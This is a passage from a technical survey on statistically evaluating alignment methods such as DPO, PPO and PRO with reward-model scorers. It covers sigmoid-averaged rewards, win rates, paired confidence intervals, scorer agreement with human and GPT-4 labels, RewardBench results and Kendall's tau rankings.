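Song and colleagues put each score through the logistic (sigmoid) function, which maps it to between 0 and 1, before averaging. They did this to keep their scorer's occasional extreme values from having too much influence on the average. The rewards they report for PRO and its rivals are therefore sigmoid means, shown on a scale of 0 to 100. Unlike a difference in raw means, a difference in sigmoid means depends on c(x).

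The table shows how this can happen with two methods and two prompts. In the lower half, the scorer has an offset of 4 on prompt 2, which changes none of its preferences.

| Method | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Raw mean | Sigmoid mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| A, with 4 added on prompt 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.50 | 0.86 |
| B, with 4 added on prompt 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

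The shift leaves B's 0.25 lead in raw means unchanged, but it puts A ahead of B in sigmoid means, where B had led. The sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat further out, so it reduces B's 1.5-point advantage on prompt 2 to 0.32 before the shift and to only 0.01 after it. A sigmoid mean therefore gives most weight to the prompts whose scores fall near zero, and the training data doesn't determine which prompts those are.

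To limit extreme values, researchers can subtract the scores before applying the sigmoid, then average σ(A's score − B's score) over the prompts. The subtraction cancels the offset, so in the example A gets 0.73 on prompt 1 and 0.18 on prompt 2, an average of 0.46, with or without the added 4. Under the Bradley–Terry interpretation, people would choose A's response 46% of the time.

### Mean difference and win rate

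The simplest way to remove the offset and limit extreme values is to use the win rate, the share of prompts on which a policy's response scores higher. If two policies write the same response, each gets half a win. But the win rate can disagree with the mean difference. If A beats B on 7 of 10 prompts by 0.2 points each and loses the other 3 by 1.0 point each, A's win rate is 70%, but its mean difference is (7 × 0.2 − 3 × 1.0) / 10 = −0.16.

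The win rate is the share of prompts on which A's response scores higher. The mean difference is how much higher or lower A scores on average, so one bad loss can outweigh several narrow wins. The mean is more useful to a developer who worries about occasional terrible responses, as long as the scorer's large gaps reflect real differences and not a few odd scores.

Averaging σ(difference) over the ten prompts estimates how often people would choose A, which neither figure does. The result is 47%. The win rate counts a lead of 0.2 points as a full win, even though such a lead only means that people should prefer A's response 55% of the time. The average is the best estimate if the scorer's probabilities are right, but any error in them also affects the average.

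Many papers report each method's win rate against the model that training started from. This gives readers a common reference point, but it doesn't show which of two methods scores higher on more prompts. Method A could beat the starting model on 80% of prompts and method B on 76%, while B still scores higher than A on most prompts. Researchers can also compare the two methods directly, using the scores they already have.

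### Uncertainty from the choice of prompts

Another set of prompts would have given a somewhat different result. To estimate how different, let dᵢ be A's score minus B's score on prompt i, and let d̄ be the average of these differences over n prompts. Miller gives the paired standard error as

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval as d̄ ± 1.96 × SE.

In the ten-prompt example, d̄ is −0.16. The seven wins are each 0.36 above it and the three losses are each 0.84 below it. The squares of these distances add up to 3.02, so the standard error is √(3.02 / 9 / 10) = 0.18 and the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.20. The data are consistent with either method being better. (With so few prompts, a multiplier of 2.26 would be more accurate than 1.96 and would widen the interval slightly.)

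If the same pattern held over 1,000 prompts, the interval for the mean difference would be −0.19 to −0.13, and the interval for A's win rate would be 67% to 73%. A would then be clearly ahead on win rate and clearly behind on mean score. Collecting more prompts can't resolve this disagreement, so researchers should decide which question they are asking before they see the results.

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) sets out a paired version:

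1. Draw n prompts at random from the n test prompts, allowing repeats.
2. Use the same draw for every method, and compute the difference between their means.
3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as the interval.

In the ten-prompt example, the mean difference in a draw depends only on how many of A's losses the draw contains. It is 0.20 with no losses, and each loss lowers it by 0.12. The middle 95% of draws contain between zero and six losses, so the interval is again −0.52 to 0.20. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for an ordinary mean over many prompts, but it is useful for more complicated statistics, such as a median or a method's rank among six.

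Pairing the two methods' scores by prompt can greatly narrow the confidence interval for the difference between their means. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 4 over 1,000 prompts, mostly because of the offset, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. Method A's mean is 0.25 higher. Treating the two means as independent gives a standard error of 0.18 for their difference and an interval from −0.10 to 0.60. Pairing the scores reduces the standard error to 0.057 and gives an interval from 0.14 to 0.36. Papers that print a separate error bar for each method can therefore make a real lead look like noise.

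### One response per prompt or several

At any temperature above 0, a policy would generate a different response if given the same prompt again. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes intervals from tables of scores, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Researchers can reduce this noise by sampling several responses per prompt and averaging their scores.

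Researchers who sample several responses per prompt should average the score differences within each prompt before computing the standard error. Suppose the differences have a variance of 0.2 from the choice of prompt and 0.4 from the randomness of the responses. With 1,000 prompts and one response each, the standard error is 0.024. Four responses each reduce it to 0.017. Treating the 4,000 differences as independent would give 0.012, which is too small because differences from the same prompt are correlated. Using 4,000 different prompts with one response each would achieve a standard error of 0.012 with the same number of scorings. Sampling several responses per prompt is therefore worthwhile mainly when suitable prompts are scarce.

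Related prompts cause the same problem, for example when a test set includes several turns of one conversation or the same question in many languages. Miller groups such prompts into clusters and adjusts the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

### A reporting format to follow

Sun and colleagues report their results in a format that other researchers could copy. For each method, they give the policy's average reward and its win rate over the model it started from, on both sets of test prompts. They compare DPO, several of its variants and two online methods, in which the policy writes new responses during training. The online methods are RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and their own rpo-bwd, which trains the policy so that its implied scores for a set of responses match a reward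 model's scores. Rpo-bwd also has an offline version, which trains on responses collected in advance. At each of two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, every policy starts from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model. The table shows part of their results for the 70-billion-parameter policies.

| Method | Average reward, LMSYS | Win rate, LMSYS | Average reward, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
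|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.469 | 50% | 5.671 | 50% |
| DPO | 5.805 | 81.7% | 5.926 | 82.2% |
| SimPO (a DPO variant) | 5.794 | 79.6% | 5.907 | 77.0% |
| Offline rpo-bwd (two responses per prompt) | 5.774 | 78.7% | 5.910 | 80.9% |
| RLOO | 5.796 | 78.5% | 5.924 | 76.1% |
| Online rpo-bwd | 5.916 | 85.7% | 5.992 | 85.5% |

Online rpo-bwd comes first on both measures and both prompt sets. The order of the other methods varies across the four columns, which a paper reporting only one column would not show. On AlpacaEval, DPO and RLOO have almost the same average reward, but DPO's win rate is 6.1 points higher. RLOO also has a higher average reward than offline rpo-bwd but a lower win rate. SimPO's win rate is higher than offline rpo-bwd's on LMSYS but lower on AlpacaEval.

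The researchers also give 95% intervals for the 8-billion-parameter policies, such as 70.5% ± 1.2 for DPO's win rate on LMSYS. These come from three training runs that all use the same prompts, so they show how much the result would vary if someone trained the policy again, but not how much it would vary with other prompts. A paired interval over prompts compares particular trained policies and ignores variation between training runs, so a claim about methods needs both kinds of interval.

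The 70-billion-parameter policies have no intervals because the researchers could do only one run of each. Readers can still estimate how much the win rates depend on the choice of prompts. With 805 prompts, DPO's lead of 6.1 points over RLOO has a standard error of about 2 points, even without pairing the results by prompt, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the lead. Readers can't make the same estimate for the average rewards without the score on each prompt.

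Sun and colleagues use the scorer in this experiment, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, in training as well as evaluation. This "Ground-Truth Judge", as they call it, chooses the preferred response in each training pair, supplies the rewards for the online methods in the table, and grades the results. The win rate of 85.7% therefore measures success by the judge's scores, which the experiment treats as the truth, not by human preference. The 8-billion-parameter online rpo-bwd policy's win rate on LMSYS fell from 78.6% to 57.3% when it was trained with a reward model fitted to the judge's preferences instead of the judge itself.

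## Agreement with human and GPT-4 judgements on single pairs

Before researchers let a scorer stand in for people, they can test it on pairs of responses that people have already compared. The scorer's pair-level accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that the person chose:

accuracy = (pairs in which the chosen response scores higher) / (all pairs)

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels. Papers use "accuracy" for agreement with GPT-4 labels as well as human labels, so a reader has to check which a figure refers to.

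### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

No scorer can reach 100% accuracy if people disagree with one another. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people would choose one response and 20% the other. If one rater labels each pair, a perfect scorer, which always picks the more popular response, is 80% accurate. Two raters agree with each other on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs.

Two raters would also agree 68% of the time if all raters agreed on 36% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, but a perfect scorer would then get only 68%. In general, if two raters agree at rate a, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. Using the majority choice of three raters as the label raises the ceiling, from 80% to 90% in the first example.

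*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the highest published agreement rates. It compares its trained policies with baselines on 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which response, agreed with one another 93% of the time and with GPT-4 91% of the time. The paper also cites much lower figures from other datasets. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling for OpenAI's labels between 73% and 84%.

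Much of the difference probably comes from the pairs. Developers usually collect preference data by sampling two responses from the same model, and these are often about equally good, so raters have little reason to agree on which is better. Wang, Zheng and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which a user wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

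The human evaluation instead compared improved policies with weaker ones, and some of the results were very one-sided. On harmlessness prompts, one trained policy beat its starting model in 72% of human verdicts and lost in 6%, with the rest tied. GPT-4's figures were 69% and 3%. With ties left out, two judges who picked the trained policy at these rates without reading anything would agree on 89% of pairs. Other comparisons in the paper were closer, so this doesn't explain all of the 91% agreement, but a high agreement rate can mean little when one side nearly always wins.

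The researchers also measured how GPT-4's agreement with crowdworkers changes with the difference in reward-model scores between two responses. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each on the same data in a different order. For each validation pair, they averaged the models' score gaps between the response the crowdworker chose and the one the crowdworker rejected. Then they sorted the pairs by this average and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the chosen response led by most, 54.4% of pairs where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the reward models scored the rejected response furthest above the chosen one.

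Many of the labels in that last group are probably mistakes, though GPT-4 and the reward models may also favor the same qualities, ones the crowdworkers did not. A researcher could report 95% or 54% agreement from the same dataset by choosing which pairs to include.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, checked their evaluators before using them, which few papers do. Their method, PIT, trains a model to improve an existing response, so they needed judges to decide whether the new response was better. They chose a small OpenAssistant reward model as the outside scorer. It was built on DeBERTa, a language model with 304 million parameters. They tested it on three kinds of labelled pairs, alongside three LLM judges and two reward models of their own.

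| Evaluator | HH-RLHF | Summaries | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.5% | 68.0% | 84.4% |
| PaLM 2 (Unicorn) | 67.2% | 63.3% | 83.2% |
| ChatGPT | 65.6% | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa scorer | 69.1% | 69.1% | 49.2% |
| The paper's standard reward model | 65.6% | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| The paper's PIT reward model | 65.6% | 72.7% | 96.1% |

On the first two datasets, the scorer looks as good as GPT-4, but the samples are too small to rank them. The language models and the paper's own reward models judged 128 pairs per dataset, so each result has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 percentage points. The paper lists 1,000 pairs for the DeBERTa scorer, but its figure of 69.14% would mean 691.4 correct answers. That figure matches 88.5 out of 128, or 88 correct answers and a tie counted as half, so the scorer's results on these two datasets may also come from 128 pairs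 each.

The 35-point gap on the synthetic data is too large to be noise. Each synthetic prompt sets several requirements, and PaLM 2 wrote one response that met all of them and another that met only some. In one example, the user wants a tagline for a roller-coaster company in a fixed format, with part of it in HTML. The two taglines are almost the same, but only one has HTML tags. The researchers note that the response labelled as better doesn't necessarily have better content, because the label depends only on how well the response follows the instructions.

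The DeBERTa scorer had been trained on HH-RLHF and the summaries but not on the synthetic data, where it did no better than chance. The paper's own reward models had been trained on the synthetic data and did very well, though their much larger size may explain part of their advantage. The researchers therefore sensibly used only GPT-4 to evaluate on the synthetic data. Without the check, they would have had scores that looked normal but were uninformative. A scorer's accuracy on familiar data does not assure its accuracy on a new kind of prompt, even one as simple as a request for HTML.

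Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar verdicts either. On HH-RLHF, the researchers compared PIT with Self-Refine, which prompts a model to criticise and rewrite its own response. GPT-4 favoured Self-Refine by 3.9 percentage points and the DeBERTa scorer favoured PIT by 3.7, while human raters favoured PIT by 23.5. The researchers attribute GPT-4's choice to its bias towards long, detailed responses. They also note that the DeBERTa scorer and PIT were trained on the same data, so the scorer's agreement with the human raters is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems.

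### Reward models that alignment papers have relied on

Liu and colleagues tested reward models from earlier alignment papers on their cleaned version of HH-RLHF, where the labels are GPT-4's choices. The table shows part of their results. The "online" pairs are those Anthropic collected while repeatedly updating its policies.

| Reward model | Harmless | Helpful | Helpful, online | Mixed test set |
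|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 45.3% | 66.1% | 58.5% | 66.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 53.6% | 58.4% | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 73.6% | 71.4% | 64.2% | 72.2% |
| Beaver-7B | 61.8% | 25.4% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.5% | 70.0% | 60.2% | 70.2% |
| Starling-7B | 75.8% | 79.5% | 64.8% | 78.2% |
| Starling-34B | 77.3% | 80.5% | 74.0% | 80.2% |

Several of these models are poor substitutes for GPT-4, and the researchers suspect that unreliable scorers explain some of the impressive results in alignment papers. It is harder to tell whether the models are equally poor substitutes for people. GPT-4 reversed the crowdworkers' choice in 28% of the pairs that remained in the mixed test set and in 45% of the online pairs. A scorer that predicted every crowdworker's choice would therefore get 72% on the mixed set, about the same as Pythia-6.9B, and only 55% on the online pairs. The two Starling models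 come first on the mixed set, but they were trained on GPT-4's rankings, which gave them an advantage on these labels.

The paper includes one check against human judgement. Human raters scored responses from a policy trained with PPO, and the researchers compared average human scores with average rewards on five parts of each test set. Starling-34B's average rewards followed the human averages reasonably well, but GPT-J's did not. The comparison is coarse because it uses only five averages per test set, but it doesn't depend on GPT-4's labels.

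The model called Pythia-6.9B may be the OpenAssistant scorer that Xu and colleagues used to compare DPO with PPO. A footnote links to the base language model instead of a reward model, so the match is too uncertain to justify quoting the 72.2% as that scorer's accuracy.

Beaver-7B's 25.4% on helpful pairs is so far below chance that the cause must be systematic. It could be a real preference that GPT-4 doesn't share, or a fault in the set-up such as the wrong template. The same paper reports 87.4% accuracy for Beaver-7B on the Chat section of RewardBench, so the model can recognise some good responses.

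### RewardBench and its harder successor

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench partly because annotator disagreement limits the accuracy a scorer can reach on older preference test sets. They put this ceiling at 60% to 70%. For much of the new benchmark, they chose pairs in which one response is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. A good scorer should get every such pair right. However, these pairs mostly test whether a scorer notices mistakes, and are a weaker test of its judgement on matters of taste, such as tone or how much detail people want.

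RewardBench has four main sections:

- Chat has 358 pairs with a fairly clear difference in quality. In the easiest, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one response and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the other.
- Chat Hard has 456 pairs, many of them with a rejected response that reads well but answers a slightly different question.
- Safety has 740 pairs that test whether a scorer favours refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous.
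- Reasoning has 1,431 pairs of correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and programming.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, averages accuracy on four older preference test sets and counts half as much as each of the others. ArmoRM, the leader in 2024, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the main sections and 74.3 on Prior Sets, so its total was (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0. Its Prior Sets score is above the supposed limit of 70%, which is possible because a good scorer can agree with a rater more often than a second rater does. Some of the older sets may also be cleaner than others.

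Reward models that performed similarly on easy pairs differed on Chat Hard. UltraRM, which Kanai and colleagues later used as a scorer, got 58.6%, while Ziya-7B and Starling-7B got about 46%, worse than guessing. Starling-34B averaged 57.2%, but on the pairs where the rejected response answered a similar but different prompt, it picked the right response only 31.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues chose this model as their most reliable scorer. It may have worked well on HH-RLHF, where both responses usually address the question, but it would be a bad choice for comparing methods that differ in how closely they follow instructions.

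By 2025, the leading models were scoring close to the maximum on the original benchmark. *RewardBench 2* replaced it with 1,865 prompts in six domains, about 70% of them unpublished prompts from real users. In five domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the scorer must rank the correct one first, so random guessing gets 25%. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A scorer does well if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one and doesn't strongly favour "red" over "green". The final score is the plain average of the six domains.

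Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the new benchmark than on the first version. Harder prompts explain part of the fall, but the format explains some of it too, because the correct response must beat three incorrect ones. A scorer that wins 90% of separate pairs would do this about 73% of the time (0.9³) if the three comparisons were independent. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because a correct response with a high score tends to win all three. A score of 73 on the new benchmark may therefore be no worse than 85 or 90 on pairs, so it isn't directly comparable with figures such as those from HH-RLHF.

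The benchmark also includes a 2025 comparison of reward models with LLM judges much stronger than GPT-4. The researchers asked each judge both to choose among four responses and to rate them one at a time, then reported its better result.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Allen AI's reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Claude Opus 4 (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
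| Factuality | 84.6 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 69.9 | 61.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 96.4 | 89.6 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 86.2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

An inexpensive 8-billion-parameter reward model beats both judges on average. It leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 18 points on Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic, but trails it by 12 points on mathematics, so Gemini would have been the better choice for comparing methods on mathematical prompts. All three reward models still score lowest on precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u", and the DeBERTa scorer did poorly on something similar in 2023. Google and Anthropic have since replaced both judges with newer models, so the order in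 the table may no longer hold.

Like its predecessor, *RewardBench 2* mostly tests whether a scorer can recognise a correct response. Language models also helped label some of its domains. For factuality, for example, two models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. Part of another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses human preferences as labels. Style-controlled tests check whether a scorer still picks the better response when length and formatting don't indicate which one that is.

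### Why accuracy depends on the test pairs

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policies optimised against it. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model was treated in turn as the true reward model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimised policies against the substitute and against the true model, and compared the gains in true score. If optimising against the true model raises the true score by 2 points and optimising against the substitute raises it by 1.5, the substitute achieves 75% of the gain.

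A substitute's accuracy on RewardBench pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this percentage for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore informative, but substitutes with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

The researchers next changed the test pairs to see which kind predicted the gains best. Using responses from the model that will be optimised gave no consistent improvement, as the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose only to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one for best-of-n, and a good response against a middling one for PPO. The researchers suggest that PPO changes a policy more than best-of-n does, so its responses end up near the top of the quality range, where the reward model's mistakes matter.

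The correlation between accuracy and gains also depended on the prompts. With best-of-n on programming prompts, the gains had a correlation of 0.72 with accuracy on programming pairs and 0.46 with accuracy on mathematics pairs. PPO showed no such clear pattern by prompt type, but its correlation weakened as the researchers reworded more of the test prompts.

These experiments concern reward models that a policy optimises, so the correlations don't carry over directly to an outside scorer. But a scorer's accuracy also depends on how far apart the responses are, as a small calculation shows. Wen and colleagues consider the case in which real quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed. Accuracy then depends only on the ratio of their standard deviations:

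accuracy = ½ + (1/π) · arctan(standard deviation of quality / standard deviation of errors)

For the accurate scorer in the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.8 for errors, this gives the 79% already mentioned. If the same scorer grades responses from two well-trained policies, whose quality varies with a standard deviation of only 0.4, its accuracy falls to 65%, even though its errors are no larger.

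New policies can also make the scorer's errors larger, because they write in ways that were absent from its training data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that as PPO moved a policy away from its starting point, their reward model became worse at distinguishing between the policy's responses. In the example, if the standard deviation of the errors rises to 1.2, accuracy drops further, to 60%. The decline that Bai and colleagues saw on responses from their best policies could come from either cause or both.

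### Testing a scorer on the responses it will grade

A published benchmark score is still useful for checking the set-up. If a researcher runs the scorer on a few hundred RewardBench pairs and gets well below the published accuracy, the template or the script is probably wrong. A result like Beaver-7B's 25% should prompt this check before anyone concludes the model is bad.

To check whether the scorer is good enough for a particular comparison, researchers need pairs from that comparison. They can take prompts from their own test set, pair one method's response with another's, and have at least two people label each pair independently without knowing which method produced which response. With 400 pairs, the 95% interval on the agreement rate is about 4.5 points either way, compared with 8 points for the 128 pairs in the PIT paper. If the study covers several kinds of prompt, each kind needs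 enough pairs for its own agreement rate, since an average over all three datasets in that paper would have partly hidden the scorer's failure on the third.

The standard for judging the scorer's agreement with a human rater is how often a second human rater agrees with the first. If the scorer matches the first rater on 66% of pairs and the second rater matches the first on 68%, the scorer predicts the first rater's choices about as well as another person does, and a more accurate scorer may not exist. If the second rater matches the first on 90%, the same 66% means that the scorer misses differences that people plainly see.

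## Agreement on which alignment method is better

A scorer that agrees with people on only two out of three pairs of responses can still rank alignment methods correctly. Researchers who compare methods need only that ranking, so the scorer doesn't have to be right on every prompt.

### Why random errors cancel and systematic errors do not

Suppose people prefer method A's response on 600 of 1,000 prompts and method B's on the other 400. A scorer picks the response that people prefer two times in three, whichever method wrote it. It correctly gives A the win on 400 of the first 600 prompts and wrongly gives A the win on 133 of the other 400. A's measured win rate is 53.3%, when the true one is 60%. In general, for a scorer with accuracy a,

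measured win rate − 50% = (2a − 1) × (true win rate − 50%)

When the reward model's accuracy is two-thirds, a method's expected lead shrinks to a third of its size but doesn't reverse. With 1,000 prompts, the measured win rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, and method A comes out ahead about 98% of the time. With 100 prompts, the standard error rises to 5 points, and A comes out ahead only 75% of the time.

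Now suppose the scorer makes just as many mistakes but overrates B's style. It is right on 370 of the 600 prompts where A is better (62%) and on 297 of the 400 where B is better (74%). Its accuracy is still 667 out of 1,000, but A gets only 473 wins (370 correct and 103 incorrect) to B's 527, so B comes first. Adding prompts makes this worse, because it narrows the confidence interval around an incorrect win rate.

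In this example, a difference of 7 points between the two accuracy rates is enough to eliminate A's lead. Researchers with a human-labelled sample can look for it by computing the scorer's accuracy separately on the pairs that each method won. With 400 labelled pairs, they would know the difference only to within about 9 points, so they can detect a large bias but will often miss one of 7 points.

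### Kendall's tau, and the order of DPO and PPO

Method-level agreement is how closely two evaluators agree on the ranking of whole methods. A common measure is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of methods and note whether the two evaluators put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and it averages 0 for unrelated rankings. Five methods make ten pairs, so each pair that the two rankings order differently lowers τ by 0.2.

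Xu and colleagues provide enough data to work out this agreement for the OpenAssistant scorer. They had GPT-4 compare each method's responses with the responses that crowdworkers had chosen in HH-RLHF and, separately, with those of a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which had only learned to imitate good responses. GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

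| Method | Scorer's average | GPT-4 against chosen responses (win/tie/lose) | Wins minus losses | GPT-4 against SFT model (win/tie/lose) | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28/33/39 | −11 | 29/37/34 | −5 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37/26/37 | 0 | 34/33/33 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55/21/24 | 31 | 53/31/16 | 37 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55/18/27 | 28 | 54/33/13 | 41 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57/21/22 | 35 | 58/29/13 | 45 |

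With the chosen responses as the baseline, GPT-4's ranking matches the scorer's on nine of the ten pairs of methods and reverses DPO and iterative DPO, so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. With the SFT model as the baseline, the two rankings are identical, so τ = 1.0. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five methods give a τ of 0.8 or more, so this agreement is unlikely to be luck.

However, most of this agreement comes from easy pairs. RRHF and PRO score about the same as the SFT model (0.532), and the other three methods score far higher. A scorer that could only tell these two groups apart would order six of the ten pairs correctly. If it guessed the other four, its τ would average 0.6.

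The scorer rates iterative DPO 0.067 above DPO, a larger gap than the 0.040 between PPO and iterative DPO. GPT-4's verdicts show almost no difference between DPO and iterative DPO. In wins minus losses, DPO does 3 points better than iterative DPO against the chosen responses and 4 points worse against the SFT model. Averaged over the two references, DPO gets 34 and iterative DPO gets 34.5. With only 100 prompts, each of these results has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, so GPT-4's verdicts are too few to show whether the scorer is right or wrong.

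Xu and colleagues also report direct comparisons, in which human raters preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29% and PPO to iterative DPO by 38% to 33%. GPT-4 preferred PPO by 42% to 30% and 36% to 28%, respectively. Iterative DPO came closer to PPO than DPO did with both the human raters and GPT-4, which weakly supports the scorer's order. The paper doesn't compare DPO directly with iterative DPO, which would have been a better test.

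GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same verdict on only 60% of the PPO–DPO pairs and 61% of the others. If ties count as a third verdict, two evaluators choosing at random with the same verdict frequencies would agree on about a third of the pairs. GPT-4 and the raters both ranked PPO first overall, although they often disagreed about individual pairs.

GPT-4 was told to judge only which response was "more helpful". HH-RLHF also contains prompts that invite harmful answers, and the scorer was trained partly on harmlessness judgements. Some disagreement between GPT-4 and the scorer may therefore come from GPT-4's instructions rather than from scorer error.

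Even perfect agreement would apply only to these trained policies, because a method's rank can change with its training settings. When Xu and colleagues doubled PPO's penalty for drifting from its reference model, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.629, below iterative DPO's 0.678.

### PRO's check on its own scorer

Song and colleagues tested PRO, trained on the original HH-RLHF data, against the responses that crowdworkers had chosen. GPT-4 preferred PRO's response 55.0% of the time and the chosen response 40.6%. Human annotators preferred PRO's response 22.5% of the time and the chosen response 21.3%, and called the other 56.3% ties. They conclude that both GPT-4 and the annotators favoured PRO "significantly", and that this supports their scorer as well as their method.

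The paper doesn't give the sample size, but it was probably 80 prompts, 20 from each of the four parts of HH-RLHF, because the human results for each part are all multiples of 5%. With 80 prompts, the overall human percentages correspond to exactly 18 wins, 45 ties and 17 losses for PRO, a lead of one prompt. The 95% interval for wins minus losses runs from about −13 to 16 percentage points.

GPT-4's lead of 14.4 points is within the margin of error. Its percentages are consistent with 160 verdicts, two for each of the 80 prompts. The margin would be about 15 points if the two verdicts on a prompt were independent, and about 21 if they were always the same.

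The results for the separate parts of the dataset also vary a good deal:

| Part of HH-RLHF | GPT-4: PRO wins / loses | People: PRO wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60.0% / 35.0% | 20% / 25% |
| Helpful, base | 77.5% / 22.5% | 20% / 20% |
| Helpful, online | 27.5% / 60.0% | 20% / 30% |
| Helpful, rejection | 55.0% / 45.0% | 30% / 10% |

On the base helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 favoured PRO by 55 points, while the human annotators were evenly split. With 20 prompts in each part, any one row is weak evidence, but the human column does not support the claim that people preferred PRO. It is consistent with the weaker claim that PRO's responses are about as good as the ones crowdworkers had chosen. At this rate of ties, distinguishing a 5-point lead from zero would take about 670 prompts.

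The test provides even less evidence about the scorer. The results table has no average score for the chosen responses, so readers can't check whether PRO also scores higher than they do. The annotators also don't compare PRO with DPO or any other trained method, even though the paper uses the scorer to rank those methods.

Xu and colleagues' results reverse Song and colleagues' ranking of PRO and DPO. With the original HH-RLHF data, Song and colleagues' scorer gave PRO 55.35, DPO 52.75 and plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) 48.83. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PRO scored slightly below the SFT model and well below DPO. In GPT-4's evaluation, PRO was about level with the SFT model but also well behind DPO. The two groups started from different versions of Llama and ran their own implementations. Song and colleagues also averaged sigmoid scores, which can change a ranking by itself. In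 both papers, the method the researchers were arguing for came first. A scorer may rank one group's policies correctly even if another group, training the same methods, would get the opposite order.

### RLCD: when GPT-4 and people disagree

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) used much larger samples in *RLCD*. Their method, RLCD, produces preference data without human labels. It prompts a language model for two contrasting responses, such as a harmless one and a harmful one, and labels the harmless one as preferred. The main alternative, RLAIF, generates two responses from the same prompt and has a language model choose between them. Both methods then train a reward model on the pairs and run PPO on LLaMA-7B. The researchers generated the preference data with either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B.

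For each comparison, people rated 200 pairs on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 chose the better response in 1,000 pairs. The researchers converted the human ratings so that the two methods' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a draw. The table shows RLCD's results against RLAIF. The last column gives the share of human-rated pairs on which GPT-4 and people chose the same response.

| Task and data model | People: RLCD / RLAIF | GPT-4: RLCD / RLAIF | Pair-level agreement |
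|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 5.62 / 3.38 | 84.8% / 15.2% | 76.1% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 5.88 / 3.12 | 85.4% / 14.6% | 74.7% |
| Story outlines, 7B | 5.97 / 3.03 | 78.5% / 21.5% | 77.5% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 4.71 / 4.29 | 60.3% / 39.7% | 75.4% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47.8% / 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Story outlines, 30B | 4.76 / 4.24 | 35.9% / 64.1% | 59.0% |

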